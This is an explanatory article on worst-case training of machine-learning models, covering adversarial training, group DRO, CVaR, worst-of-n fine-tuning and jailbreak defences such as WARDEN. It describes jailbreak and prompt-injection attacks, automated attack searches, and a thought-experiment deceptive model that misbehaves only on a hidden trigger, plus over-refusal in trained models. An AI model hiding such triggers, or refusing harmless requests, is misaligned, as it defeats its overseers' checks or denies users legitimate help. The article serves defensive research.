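# Training on the worst case: how adversarial and group-robust training behave, and whether the robustness lasts

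## What does it mean to train a model on its worst case?

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. Developers usually lower the mean loss over many training examples. Worst-case training instead lowers the largest loss. A search procedure looks for the inputs, groups of data or sampled answers on which the current model does worst, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there. Researchers worked out most of the method on image classifiers and later applied it to language models, mainly to make chatbots and software agents resist people who try to misuse or hijack them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained an attacker model with about as much computing power as some of its largest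 reinforcement-learning runs, and used the attacks to train GPT-5.6.

### A good average and a bad failure

Average-case training, which the literature also calls empirical risk minimisation, solves

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

where θ stands for the weights, each $x_i$ is an input, each $y_i$ its right answer and L the loss. The standard solver is gradient descent. It computes the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest (the gradient), takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats this many thousands of times on small random batches of examples.

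A model with a low average loss can still fail badly on a small group of examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a classifier could get all 56 wrong and still score 98.8% on the training set. The network they trained on average loss classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but only 60.0% in its worst combination of bird and background. When they trained a network the same way to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs, its accuracy was 94.8% overall and 41.1% in its worst group.

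Nobody was attacking those classifiers, and the gap widens when someone does. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set. The network read 99.2% of the digits correctly, but only 6.4% after an algorithm slightly altered the pixels.

### The min-max objective

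A worst-case objective has the general form

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; L(\theta, c)$$

and is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and searches the set $\mathcal{C}$ for the case c with the highest loss. The outer minimisation holds that case fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss on it. The new weights have a new worst case, so the search starts again.

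This alternation might not work, because a step that helps against one case could raise the maximum loss somewhere else. Mądry and colleagues point to Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the true worst case gives a direction that lowers the maximum. The theorem's assumptions don't hold for neural networks, because their functions have kinks and the search only approximates the worst case. The loss under attack still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

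The set $\mathcal{C}$ is the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. For images, a common choice lets the attacker change every pixel by at most some amount ε. The set can be too large for any classifier to succeed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. If the set is too small, the training leaves out attacks that people will use. Robustness can also fail to extend beyond the set. The digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 0.3 lost accuracy sharply soon after the attacker's ε passed that value.

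In principle, a low worst-case loss guarantees that no allowed attack works. But the search may miss the true worst case, so a low training loss can mean either a robust model or a weak search. To check their search on images, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated cases with much higher loss might still exist.

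### Perturbed inputs and neglected groups

In this literature, the worst case is a perturbed input, a group of examples, or the worst of several sampled attacks or answers.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) brought perturbed inputs to prominence in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that tiny changes fool a network because the changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single change does. This suggested the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes little compute. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Adversarial training then mixes these attacked images into the training data, recomputing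 them as the model changes. This cut a digit classifier's error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size, which mostly cancels out, left the error rate between 86% and 91%, so the improvement came from searching for bad perturbations.

Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective in the form that later work adopted:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

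Here δ is the perturbation and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The maximum is inside the average, so training minimizes the average loss over images, with each image perturbed to its worst case. They also replaced the single step of Goodfellow and colleagues with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Their digit network kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack they ran, and their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 45.8%.

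Group DRO turns the nesting around, taking the average within each group $P_g$ and the maximum over groups:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

It belongs to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst expected loss over a set of data distributions that the model might meet. Sagawa and colleagues warn that too broad a set produces pessimistic models, fitted to distributions that will never occur. They therefore allow only mixtures of groups defined in advance by a person, such as waterbirds on land. A mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group, and the worst expected loss is the maximum above.

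*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) was an early application of the group form to language models. It treats topics as the groups, so that a model trained on a news corpus should handle any mixture of politics, business and food. Training on the worst individual sentences had proved too conservative, because the worst sentences in a corpus may not be valid sentences.

### Language models and the worst of n answers

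A language model writes by repeatedly sampling a token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution over what could come next. After a first stage of training on a very large body of text, developers fine-tune it: they continue gradient descent on a smaller set of examples chosen to shape its behaviour. Many then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model, usually trained on people's comparisons of answers, scores the language model's output, and training raises the expected score. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, write the problem as

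$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where π is the model, x the prompt, y the answer and r the reward. The last term, a measure of the distance between two distributions scaled by β, keeps the model close to the version $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ it started from.

RLHF is also average-case training, because that formula contains an expectation. This matters because a user can ask again. If a model gives a forbidden answer 1% of the time, it has a 63% chance of giving at least one such answer in 100 independent tries. An attacker can draw N answers and keep the worst, a procedure Balashankar and colleagues call worst-of-N. They proved that a developer can prepare a model for this procedure by running ordinary RLHF on a suitably transformed reward.

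Refusal training should have removed most of the forbidden answers at issue. In this training, developers fine-tune or reward a model for declining harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on making a virus spread more easily. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to help anyway, for instance by rewording the request or presenting it as role-play. Prompt injection is a different problem, in which text from an untrusted or less privileged source makes the model disobey its developer or user. Wallace and colleagues distinguish direct injections, which a user types to override the developer's instructions, from indirect ones, which appear in a web page, file or tool output that an agent reads while working for someone else.

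The usual measure for both is the attack success rate (ASR). Some papers report the share of individual attempts that succeed. In tests that give attackers a fixed number of queries, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attempt succeeds, so their ASR is a worst-of-n figure that rises with the number of queries allowed. Readers can rarely compare rates from different papers without knowing how many attempts each rate covers.

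*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) starts from the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues and changes the set of allowed attacks. The attacker may append a fixed number of tokens to the prompt or shift the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents each token. The loss also changes meaning. As *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out, an image classifier should still label an altered photograph of a cat as a cat, while a language model has to avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. For agents, the threat model becomes a list of the attacker's permissions. In the training of GPT-Red, the attacker could alter a single tool response or a few unprivileged files and query the defending model a limited number of times,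 but it could not alter privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent.

### Why alignment researchers want more than a good average

Average performance is a reasonable target for many products, since an occasional error does little harm. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, are thinking of systems for which one error could be very harmful. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) started from that premise and brought adversarial training into language-model safety work. People used a search tool to look for failures in a classifier meant to keep injuries out of generated text.

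Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) borrows Paul Christiano's distinction between performing well and behaving acceptably. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful are acceptable, but deceiving an overseer might not be. Christiano attaches two conditions to the idea. Developers can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward, and requiring acceptable behaviour everywhere should not make a hard training problem much harder. Only acceptability therefore has to hold in the worst case, while performance can be judged on average. Christiano narrows the worst-case requirement further, to avoiding failures in which a system stays competent while working towards a goal nobody intended. He thinks eliminating plain incompetence in strange situations is neither possible nor necessary.

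Could developers simply include acceptability in the average loss? Hubinger's answer includes a short calculation. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably at all n steps of training and will take m steps in deployment, and that before training every failure rate seemed equally likely. The chance of at least one unacceptable act in deployment is then

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean training steps, the risk is about 1% over ten thousand steps of deployment, 50% over a million, and 99% over a hundred million. A more optimistic prior would give smaller numbers. But the formula also assumes that deployment looks exactly like training, which likely understates the risk.

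The calculation would not apply to a model that could tell the two apart. Hubinger repeats an example of Christiano's in which a deceptive model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. No adversary could produce that input during training, but somebody might publish the factors later. The post also mentions the date as a simpler trigger, although an adversary could type a future date during training. Christiano proposes relaxing the adversary's task so that it only has to describe a kind of situation in which the model would misbehave, without constructing an example. This is a thought experiment about models more deceptive than any that existed in 2019, but it identifies a limit of ordinary adversarial training, which can penalise only the failures that its search can construct.

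Robustness also matters to alignment plans that never mention attackers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, observes that most such plans rely on helper models, such as reward models, to train or check a main model. If some outputs receive undeservedly high scores from a reward model, training the main model to score highly also searches for those outputs. The essay argues that machine-learning systems are exploitable by default, and that extensive robustness research had produced only modest progress.

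### Four recurring difficulties

One difficulty is that the loss may oscillate without converging. The worst case changes whenever the weights change, so an update against the current worst case can undo the gains made against an earlier one.

Adversarial training can also overfit to known attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only on a one-step attack with large perturbations learned to resist that attack but had no robustness against the multi-step version. Language models show a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues note that an adversarially trained model may refuse an optimised attack string, then comply when the same request is written in the past tense or in another language.

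Making a model robust also reduces its capability. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. In language models, the reduction often appears as over-refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2, an earlier method that trains on attack suffixes, often refused harmless requests.

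The remaining difficulty is making the robustness last. Attackers can study a finished model for as long as they like and design attacks against its particular defences. Its developers, or anyone else with a copy of the weights, may also fine-tune it for another purpose, and the min-max objective does not constrain how that later training affects its robustness.

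## What happens to learning when the worst examples carry the gradient?

In average-case training, each example in a batch of N has weight 1/N in the gradient. A worst-case objective concentrates that weight on a few examples, or in the extreme case on one. Training then focuses on the model's largest failures, but each step depends on less data, and its direction can change abruptly when another example becomes the worst.

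### The gradient of a maximum

Write the worst-case loss as $\phi(\theta) = \max_\delta g(\theta, \delta)$, where δ ranges over the allowed attacks. Differentiating φ looks hard, because the worst attack itself changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem removes the difficulty. If a single attack δ* attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

The gradient of the worst-case loss φ equals the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation, δ*. Mądry and colleagues give the intuition that φ and the loss under δ* are locally the same function, so they have the same gradient. This justifies alternating between searching for δ* and taking a gradient step on the model's parameters.

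When several attacks tie for the highest loss, a step that lowers the loss under one may raise it under another. Suppose two attacks produce losses of x + 2y and x − 2y, where x and y are weights that both start at zero. The gradient of the first loss is (1, 2). A step of size η against this gradient lowers the first loss to −5η but raises the second to 3η, so the maximum rises however small the step is. Decreasing x alone would lower both losses.

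Mądry and colleagues stated that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction of descent. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The original proof establishes only that the maximum rises along the gradient, and when several maximisers tie, it can rise in the opposite direction too. Latorre and colleagues proposed collecting several attacks and combining their gradients into a direction that lowers the maximum, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapts the idea to text. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. On networks built from two common components, ReLU units and batch normalisation, ordinary adversarial training performed better than the corrected method, and Latorre and colleagues had no theory to explain why.

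Gradient descent can also have trouble settling when examples are nearly tied for the highest loss. For example, a model might have one weight θ and two training examples, with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 0, and its gradient shrinks to zero there, so gradient descent settles. The maximum loss is also lowest at θ = 0, but its gradient jumps from −2 to 2 there. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent ends up alternating between about −0.11 and 0.11, and it would need smaller steps to get closer. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports larger and more variable gradients in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The usual solver, gradient descent with momentum, converges more slowly as that variance grows, so the paper proposes regulating how much each example contributes to a batch's gradient.

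Danskin's theorem also requires a true maximiser, which the search for the worst attack rarely finds in a neural network. A training step computed at a weaker attack lowers the loss under that attack but may not lower it under others. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) works through a worse case, in which the gradient at the weaker attack is zero, so training stalls while the worst-case loss stays high.

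Developers can partly check whether an attack has found the worst-case example. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes a score for how much further the loss could rise, to a first approximation, if the attack moved elsewhere in the allowed set. A high score means the search is unfinished. A score of zero doesn't guarantee that the attack found the worst case, because a search that stops at a poor local maximum also gets zero.

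Training can also appear to succeed when the search for worst cases is weak. Mądry and colleagues trained their smaller colour-photograph network only on one-step attacks. It classified 90.9% of one-step-attacked images correctly but only 87.4% of unaltered ones, so the search had evidently stopped finding hard cases. Against seven-step attacks it classified 0.0% correctly, compared with 47.1% for the same network trained on the multi-step attack.

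### Softening the maximum

A smooth substitute for the maximum avoids the jumps. The standard choice is the log-sum-exp function:

$$F_\tau(\theta) = \tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{L_i(\theta)/\tau}\Big)$$

The temperature τ sets how far it leans towards the worst case. At high temperatures $F_\tau$ approaches the average loss, and as τ falls to zero it approaches the maximum. Its gradient is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, in which example i has weight

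$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}$$

Tied examples get equal weights. For the two attacks above, the combined gradient points along x alone, and a step against it lowers both losses.

DRO gives the same formula when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between distributions. Suppose an adversary chooses weights $q_i$ for the examples to maximize the weighted loss minus τ times the divergence of those weights from uniform. The best choice is exactly $w_i$, and the maximum is $F_\tau$. If the divergence is instead capped at ε, the worst expected loss is the minimum of $\tau\varepsilon + F_\tau$ over τ. The developer then sets the radius ε, and the losses determine the temperature τ.

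A batch with nine losses of 1 and one loss of 4 shows how quickly the weight moves:

| Temperature | Value of $F_\tau$ | Weight on the large loss | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (plain average) | 1.30 | 10% | 10 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 13% | 9.9 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 69% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.86 | 98% | 1.05 |

The effective sample size is $1/\sum_i w_i^2$. If the noise in the examples' gradients is independent and equal in size, the weighted gradient is as noisy as a plain average over that many examples. At temperature 0.5, a batch of ten has an effective size barely above one. Getting an effective size of ten at temperature 1 would take a batch of about fifty, assuming one loss in ten stayed large.

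Statisticians have studied this objective under other names. Li and colleagues' *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) writes it with a tilt t = 1/τ, so that t = 0 gives the average loss and a negative t gives the largest losses the least weight. Their earlier *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that the objective increases with t. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) identifies the population version with the entropic risk function, which dates from 1972.

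Conditional value at risk (CVaR) uses a cut-off where log-sum-exp uses a gradual weighting. It is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes, and for a loss L it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\eta,\,0)\big] \Big\}$$

The minimising η is the loss threshold at which the worst fraction α begins. Examples with losses below it contribute nothing to the gradient. In the batch of ten, CVaR is 4 at α = 0.1, 2.5 at α = 0.2, and 1.3 at α = 1, where it equals the plain average.

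CVaR is also a form of DRO, in which the adversary may give any example up to 1/α times its original weight. It follows that if the smallest group makes up a fraction α of the data, the worst group's average loss can't exceed $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, a guarantee that *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) relies on. A developer can therefore protect groups that nobody has labelled. But if the smallest group is 1% of the data, setting α to match means that only 1% of the examples supply the gradient.

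### Training on the worst of n answers

For a language model, the natural set of cases is the answers it might give to one prompt. If each answer fails independently with probability p, at least one of n answers fails with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. When p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% in 100 answers and 63% in 1,000. An evaluation that samples one answer per prompt will probably miss such a rare failure.

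Let u be an answer's rank among all the answers that the model might give, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Balashankar and colleagues give the distribution of the answer that worst-of-n selects. Selection multiplies the original probability of an answer by

$$n(1-u)^{n-1}$$

Selecthe worst of n = 16 answers makes the very worst answers 16 times as likely and an answer of median quality about 2,000 times less likely. The selected answer comes from the worst tenth of outcomes with probability $1-0.9^{16}$, or 81%. Worst-of-16 selection therefore acts like CVaR at α = 0.1, but with a gradual cutoff instead of a sharp one.

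Picking the worst of 16 answers is still a weak way to find very rare failures. A failure that occurs in 0.1% of answers appears in only 1.6% of sets of 16. In the other sets, the selected answer is the worst of 16 acceptable ones, and training on it teaches the model little about the failure.

Balashankar and colleagues keep all the samples. They draw 100 answers to each prompt from the starting model, use them to estimate the rank u of any new answer, and run ordinary RLHF with $-e^{-10u}$ as the reward. Moving from the very bottom to the tenth percentile raises this reward by 0.63, while moving from the median to the top raises it by 0.007, so nearly all the incentive is to avoid bad answers.

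They fine-tuned a PaLM-2 model, one of Google's language models, on dialogues about harmful requests. They then sampled several answers from both the trained model and the starting model, and had a larger PaLM-2 model judge which model's worst answer was better. The trained model's win rate was up to 5% higher than that of the best competing method. The result supports the mathematics, but a win rate only compares models, so the winning model's worst answer can still be harmful.

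*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR directly. At each step, the method generates a batch of answers, scores them and updates the model on those with the lowest scores. A model trained only on its failures from the beginning has no successes to learn from, so the method starts with the whole batch and gradually shrinks the selected share to α. For the same reason, it starts from a model already fine-tuned on good text.

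In one test, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had to complete film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The standard deviations over three training runs were 0.37 and 0.51, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the risk-averse model also did better on two tests of toxic language. Each training batch mixes prompts, so an answer may score badly because its prompt was hostile or because the model drew an unlucky sample, and the method doesn't distinguish between these causes.

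Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define CVaR separately for each prompt, over the answers the model might give to it. They trained copies of a 70-million-parameter model at different values of α and scored each copy on tails of different widths. The table gives average scores over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of outcomes, with higher scores better:

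| Task | Training α | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |

On film reviews, training on a narrow tail improved results on that tail and lowered the broader average, although the drop in the average could be noise, since standard deviations were about 0.25 over five runs. On harmful answers, training on the narrow tail did better on both measures, so the trade-off isn't universal.

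Liu and colleagues' own method trains one model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the degree of caution after training. It performed almost as well as the separately trained copies. They also replaced the selection of low-scoring answers with a second network that predicts the threshold η, which usually performed better at the same α.

### When the worst example is a mistake

A high loss may mean that the model is failing on a hard but valid example, or that the label is wrong. As the model gets better at the task, its loss on a wrongly labelled example rises, because the correct prediction contradicts the label. If the loss of 4 in the batch of ten came from such an example, it would supply 69% of the weight at temperature 1, all of it pushing the model towards a wrong answer. With CVaR on the worst tenth of examples, if 1% of all labels are wrong and those examples all have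 losses high enough to fall in that tenth, they make up 10% of it.

Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training examples, two forms of DRO produced lower test accuracy than average-case training, and their accuracy fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next. The DRO training loss fell steadily, which suggests the optimiser was working and the objective was at fault. The researchers then removed 1,000 examples that average-case training fitted worst, in five rounds of 200. On the remaining data, DRO became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, DRO became inaccurate and unstable again, while average-case training got only slightly worse.

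Their remedy, DORO, sorts the losses in each batch, ignores a small fraction at the very top and applies DRO to the rest. They tried it on celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair, and on online comments, where it was to recognise toxicity. Accuracy on the worst group came out as follows:

| Dataset | Average-case training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
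| Online comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Training was also steadier under DORO than under CVaR. On the photographs, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs was 21.5 points under CVaR and 16.8 under DORO, though it was only 8.6 under average-case training. Zhai and colleagues used group labels on the validation data to choose the best epoch, and found no satisfactory way to choose it without them.

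Trimming can remove rare valid examples as well as errors, because the two can't be distinguished by the size of their loss. As Zhai and colleagues increased the ignored fraction, worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell. The best fraction on the photographs was about 0.5%, and the smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data, so there was little margin for removing noise without also removing the people the method was meant to protect. The best α was around 0.25, some thirty times the smallest group's share. The worst-case guarantee would require an α as small as that share, but the extra data from a larger α seems to have mattered more than the guarantee.

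*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, and that its filtering can fail even on the simple task of estimating a mean from contaminated data. This criticism concerns DORO's theoretical guarantees and does not refute the improvements Zhai and colleagues measured.

Worst-of-n training has a version of the same problem, since a reward model usually decides which answer is worst. If the reward model wrongly gives 1% of answers the lowest possible score, then with n = 16, about 15% of the sets contain at least one of these answers. Up to 15% of the answers that training penalises therefore have nothing wrong with them.

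### WARDEN: reweighting attacks on language models

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, applied log-sum-exp weighting to jailbreak defence. Their method, WARDEN, is an addition to continuous adversarial training, which perturbs a prompt's embeddings. The base method searches for a bad perturbation of each harmful prompt and then averages the losses over the batch. WARDEN replaces that average with

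$$\lambda\varepsilon + (\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on the i-th attacked prompt, B the batch size and ε the KL radius. The sum λ + κ is the temperature, and the small constant κ keeps it above zero. WARDEN thus searches for the worst perturbation within each prompt, and leans towards the worst prompts within each batch. Everything else in the base method stays the same.

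Its largest gain came on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters. The base method there was CAPO, a form of continuous adversarial training that teaches the model to prefer a safe response to a harmful one. WARDEN lowered the average ASR from 44.12% to 20.63%:

| Attack | CAPO | CAPO with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 29% | 7.5% |
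| AutoDAN, an automated search for readable jailbreaks | 25% | 15% |
| GCG, a gradient-guided search for attack strings | 55% | 27.5% |

On Zephyr-7B, another open model, the average fell from 22.62% to 12.13%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. There was little to gain where the base method had left few failures. On Llama-2-7B, CAPO had already reached 0%, and WARDEN's two versions scored 0.125% and 0.25%.

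The tests use 40 harmful requests, so a single request can change an ASR by 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues also report one figure per configuration, with no spread over training runs, so the smaller differences may well be noise. The improvement on Mistral-7B is harder to dismiss because it appears under all four attacks. However, WARDEN can only reweight attacks that the base method generates, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no guarantee against substantially different ones.

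The strength of the reweighting mattered a great deal. On Mistral-7B, the ASR was lowest at a radius of about 0.1 and rose again beyond it, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overemphasis on a few high-loss examples. A radius of 0.1 is mild: in the batch with nine losses of 1 and one of 4, it would raise the weight on the large loss from 10% to about 26%, leaving an effective sample size of nearly eight.

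Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of setting λ. The average ASR was 53.6% when they fixed it at 5, 36.9% when they learned it by gradient descent alongside the model's weights, and 20.6% when they solved for the best value on every batch. This may be because the formula's loss weights depend on the gaps between losses divided by the temperature. With a fixed temperature, the weighting drifts back towards plain averaging as training narrows the gaps. Solving for λ lowers the temperature as the gaps narrow, which keeps the shift in weights about the same size. This doesn't explain why the fixed setting did worse than CAPO with no reweighting, which had an ASR of 44.12%. Variation between training runs may account for some of that difference.

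## Does worst-group training protect the worst-off group?

Group DRO can raise accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points, but it does so reliably only when something stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Simpler methods often do about as well. Researchers have compared these methods with group DRO on the same few datasets for years, so group DRO's behaviour on those datasets is fairly well understood. Group DRO compares average losses over whole groups, so one mislabelled example distorts it less than it would distort a search for the single worst example.

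### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answers in the training data but is unrelated to why they are right. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions networks that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from hospital-specific metal tokens in the scans instead of from signs of the disease.

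In Waterbirds, the set of bird images that Sagawa and colleagues assembled, the background is the spurious feature. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background:

| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 |
| Landbird on water | 184 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 |

A classifier that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly but misclassify every bird on the "wrong" background. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough examples of the combinations that are rare in training to measure accuracy on them.

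Two other datasets recur in this literature. CelebA is the set of celebrity photographs, whose rarest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are a clue to the answer, because 76% of the pairs with one are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest.

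### How group DRO updates its weights

Group DRO gives each group g a weight $q_g$, and the weights sum to one. The model minimises the weighted loss while the weights move to increase it:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group g. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues alternates between the two:

1. Start with equal weights for all groups.
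2. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and compute the model's loss on an example from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta L}$, where L is the loss and η a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, scaled by the group's new weight, and return to step 2.

In practice the algorithm handles a batch of examples at a time. If every group appears in the batch, the update is

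$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, equal starting weights and a step size of 1. After one update, the worse group's weight is $e^{1.0}/(e^{0.2}+e^{1.0})$, or 0.69. If the losses stay the same, a second update raises it to 0.83, and after ten updates it is above 0.999. With a step size of 0.1, the weight would be only 0.52 after one update and 0.54 after two.

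The formula resembles log-sum-exp weighting, but here the weights depend on all the losses so far. If the two losses became equal after the second update, the weights would stay at 0.83 and 0.17. Training can therefore settle at a point where a hard group permanently needs more weight to keep its loss equal to an easy group's. An earlier algorithm, in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they proved that the error of their gradual version shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over T steps. The gradual version adds less than 5% to the running time.

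### Networks that fit every group perfectly

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, and BERT, a language model from 2018, with both average-case training and group DRO. They compared standard settings with two kinds of regularisation, meaning restrictions on how closely a network can fit its training data. A weight penalty adds a multiple of the squared size of the weights to the loss, and they raised that multiple at least a thousandfold. Early stopping ended training after one pass through the images or three through the sentence pairs. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test examples:

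| Dataset | Settings | Average-case training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

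Under standard settings, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. Group DRO therefore had almost no training errors left to correct, and it gained nothing on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, it gained 17 points without extra regularisation, an exception that the paper's discussion does not address.

Adding regularisation to average-case training lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. A restricted network can't fit every example, and average-case training concentrates the errors in the smallest groups, where they raise the average loss least. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, average-case training reached only 35.7% worst-group accuracy even on the training images. Group DRO reached 97.5% on those images with the same penalty, and kept most of that accuracy on the test images.

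Small groups still generalised less well than large ones. In the penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. At their best setting, $C = 2$, the term adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

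### Why long training undoes the weights

If the loss is zero on every training example, the average loss and the worst group's loss are both zero, so a model that is optimal for one objective is optimal for the other. Giving a group more weight doesn't change this, because its weighted loss is still zero.

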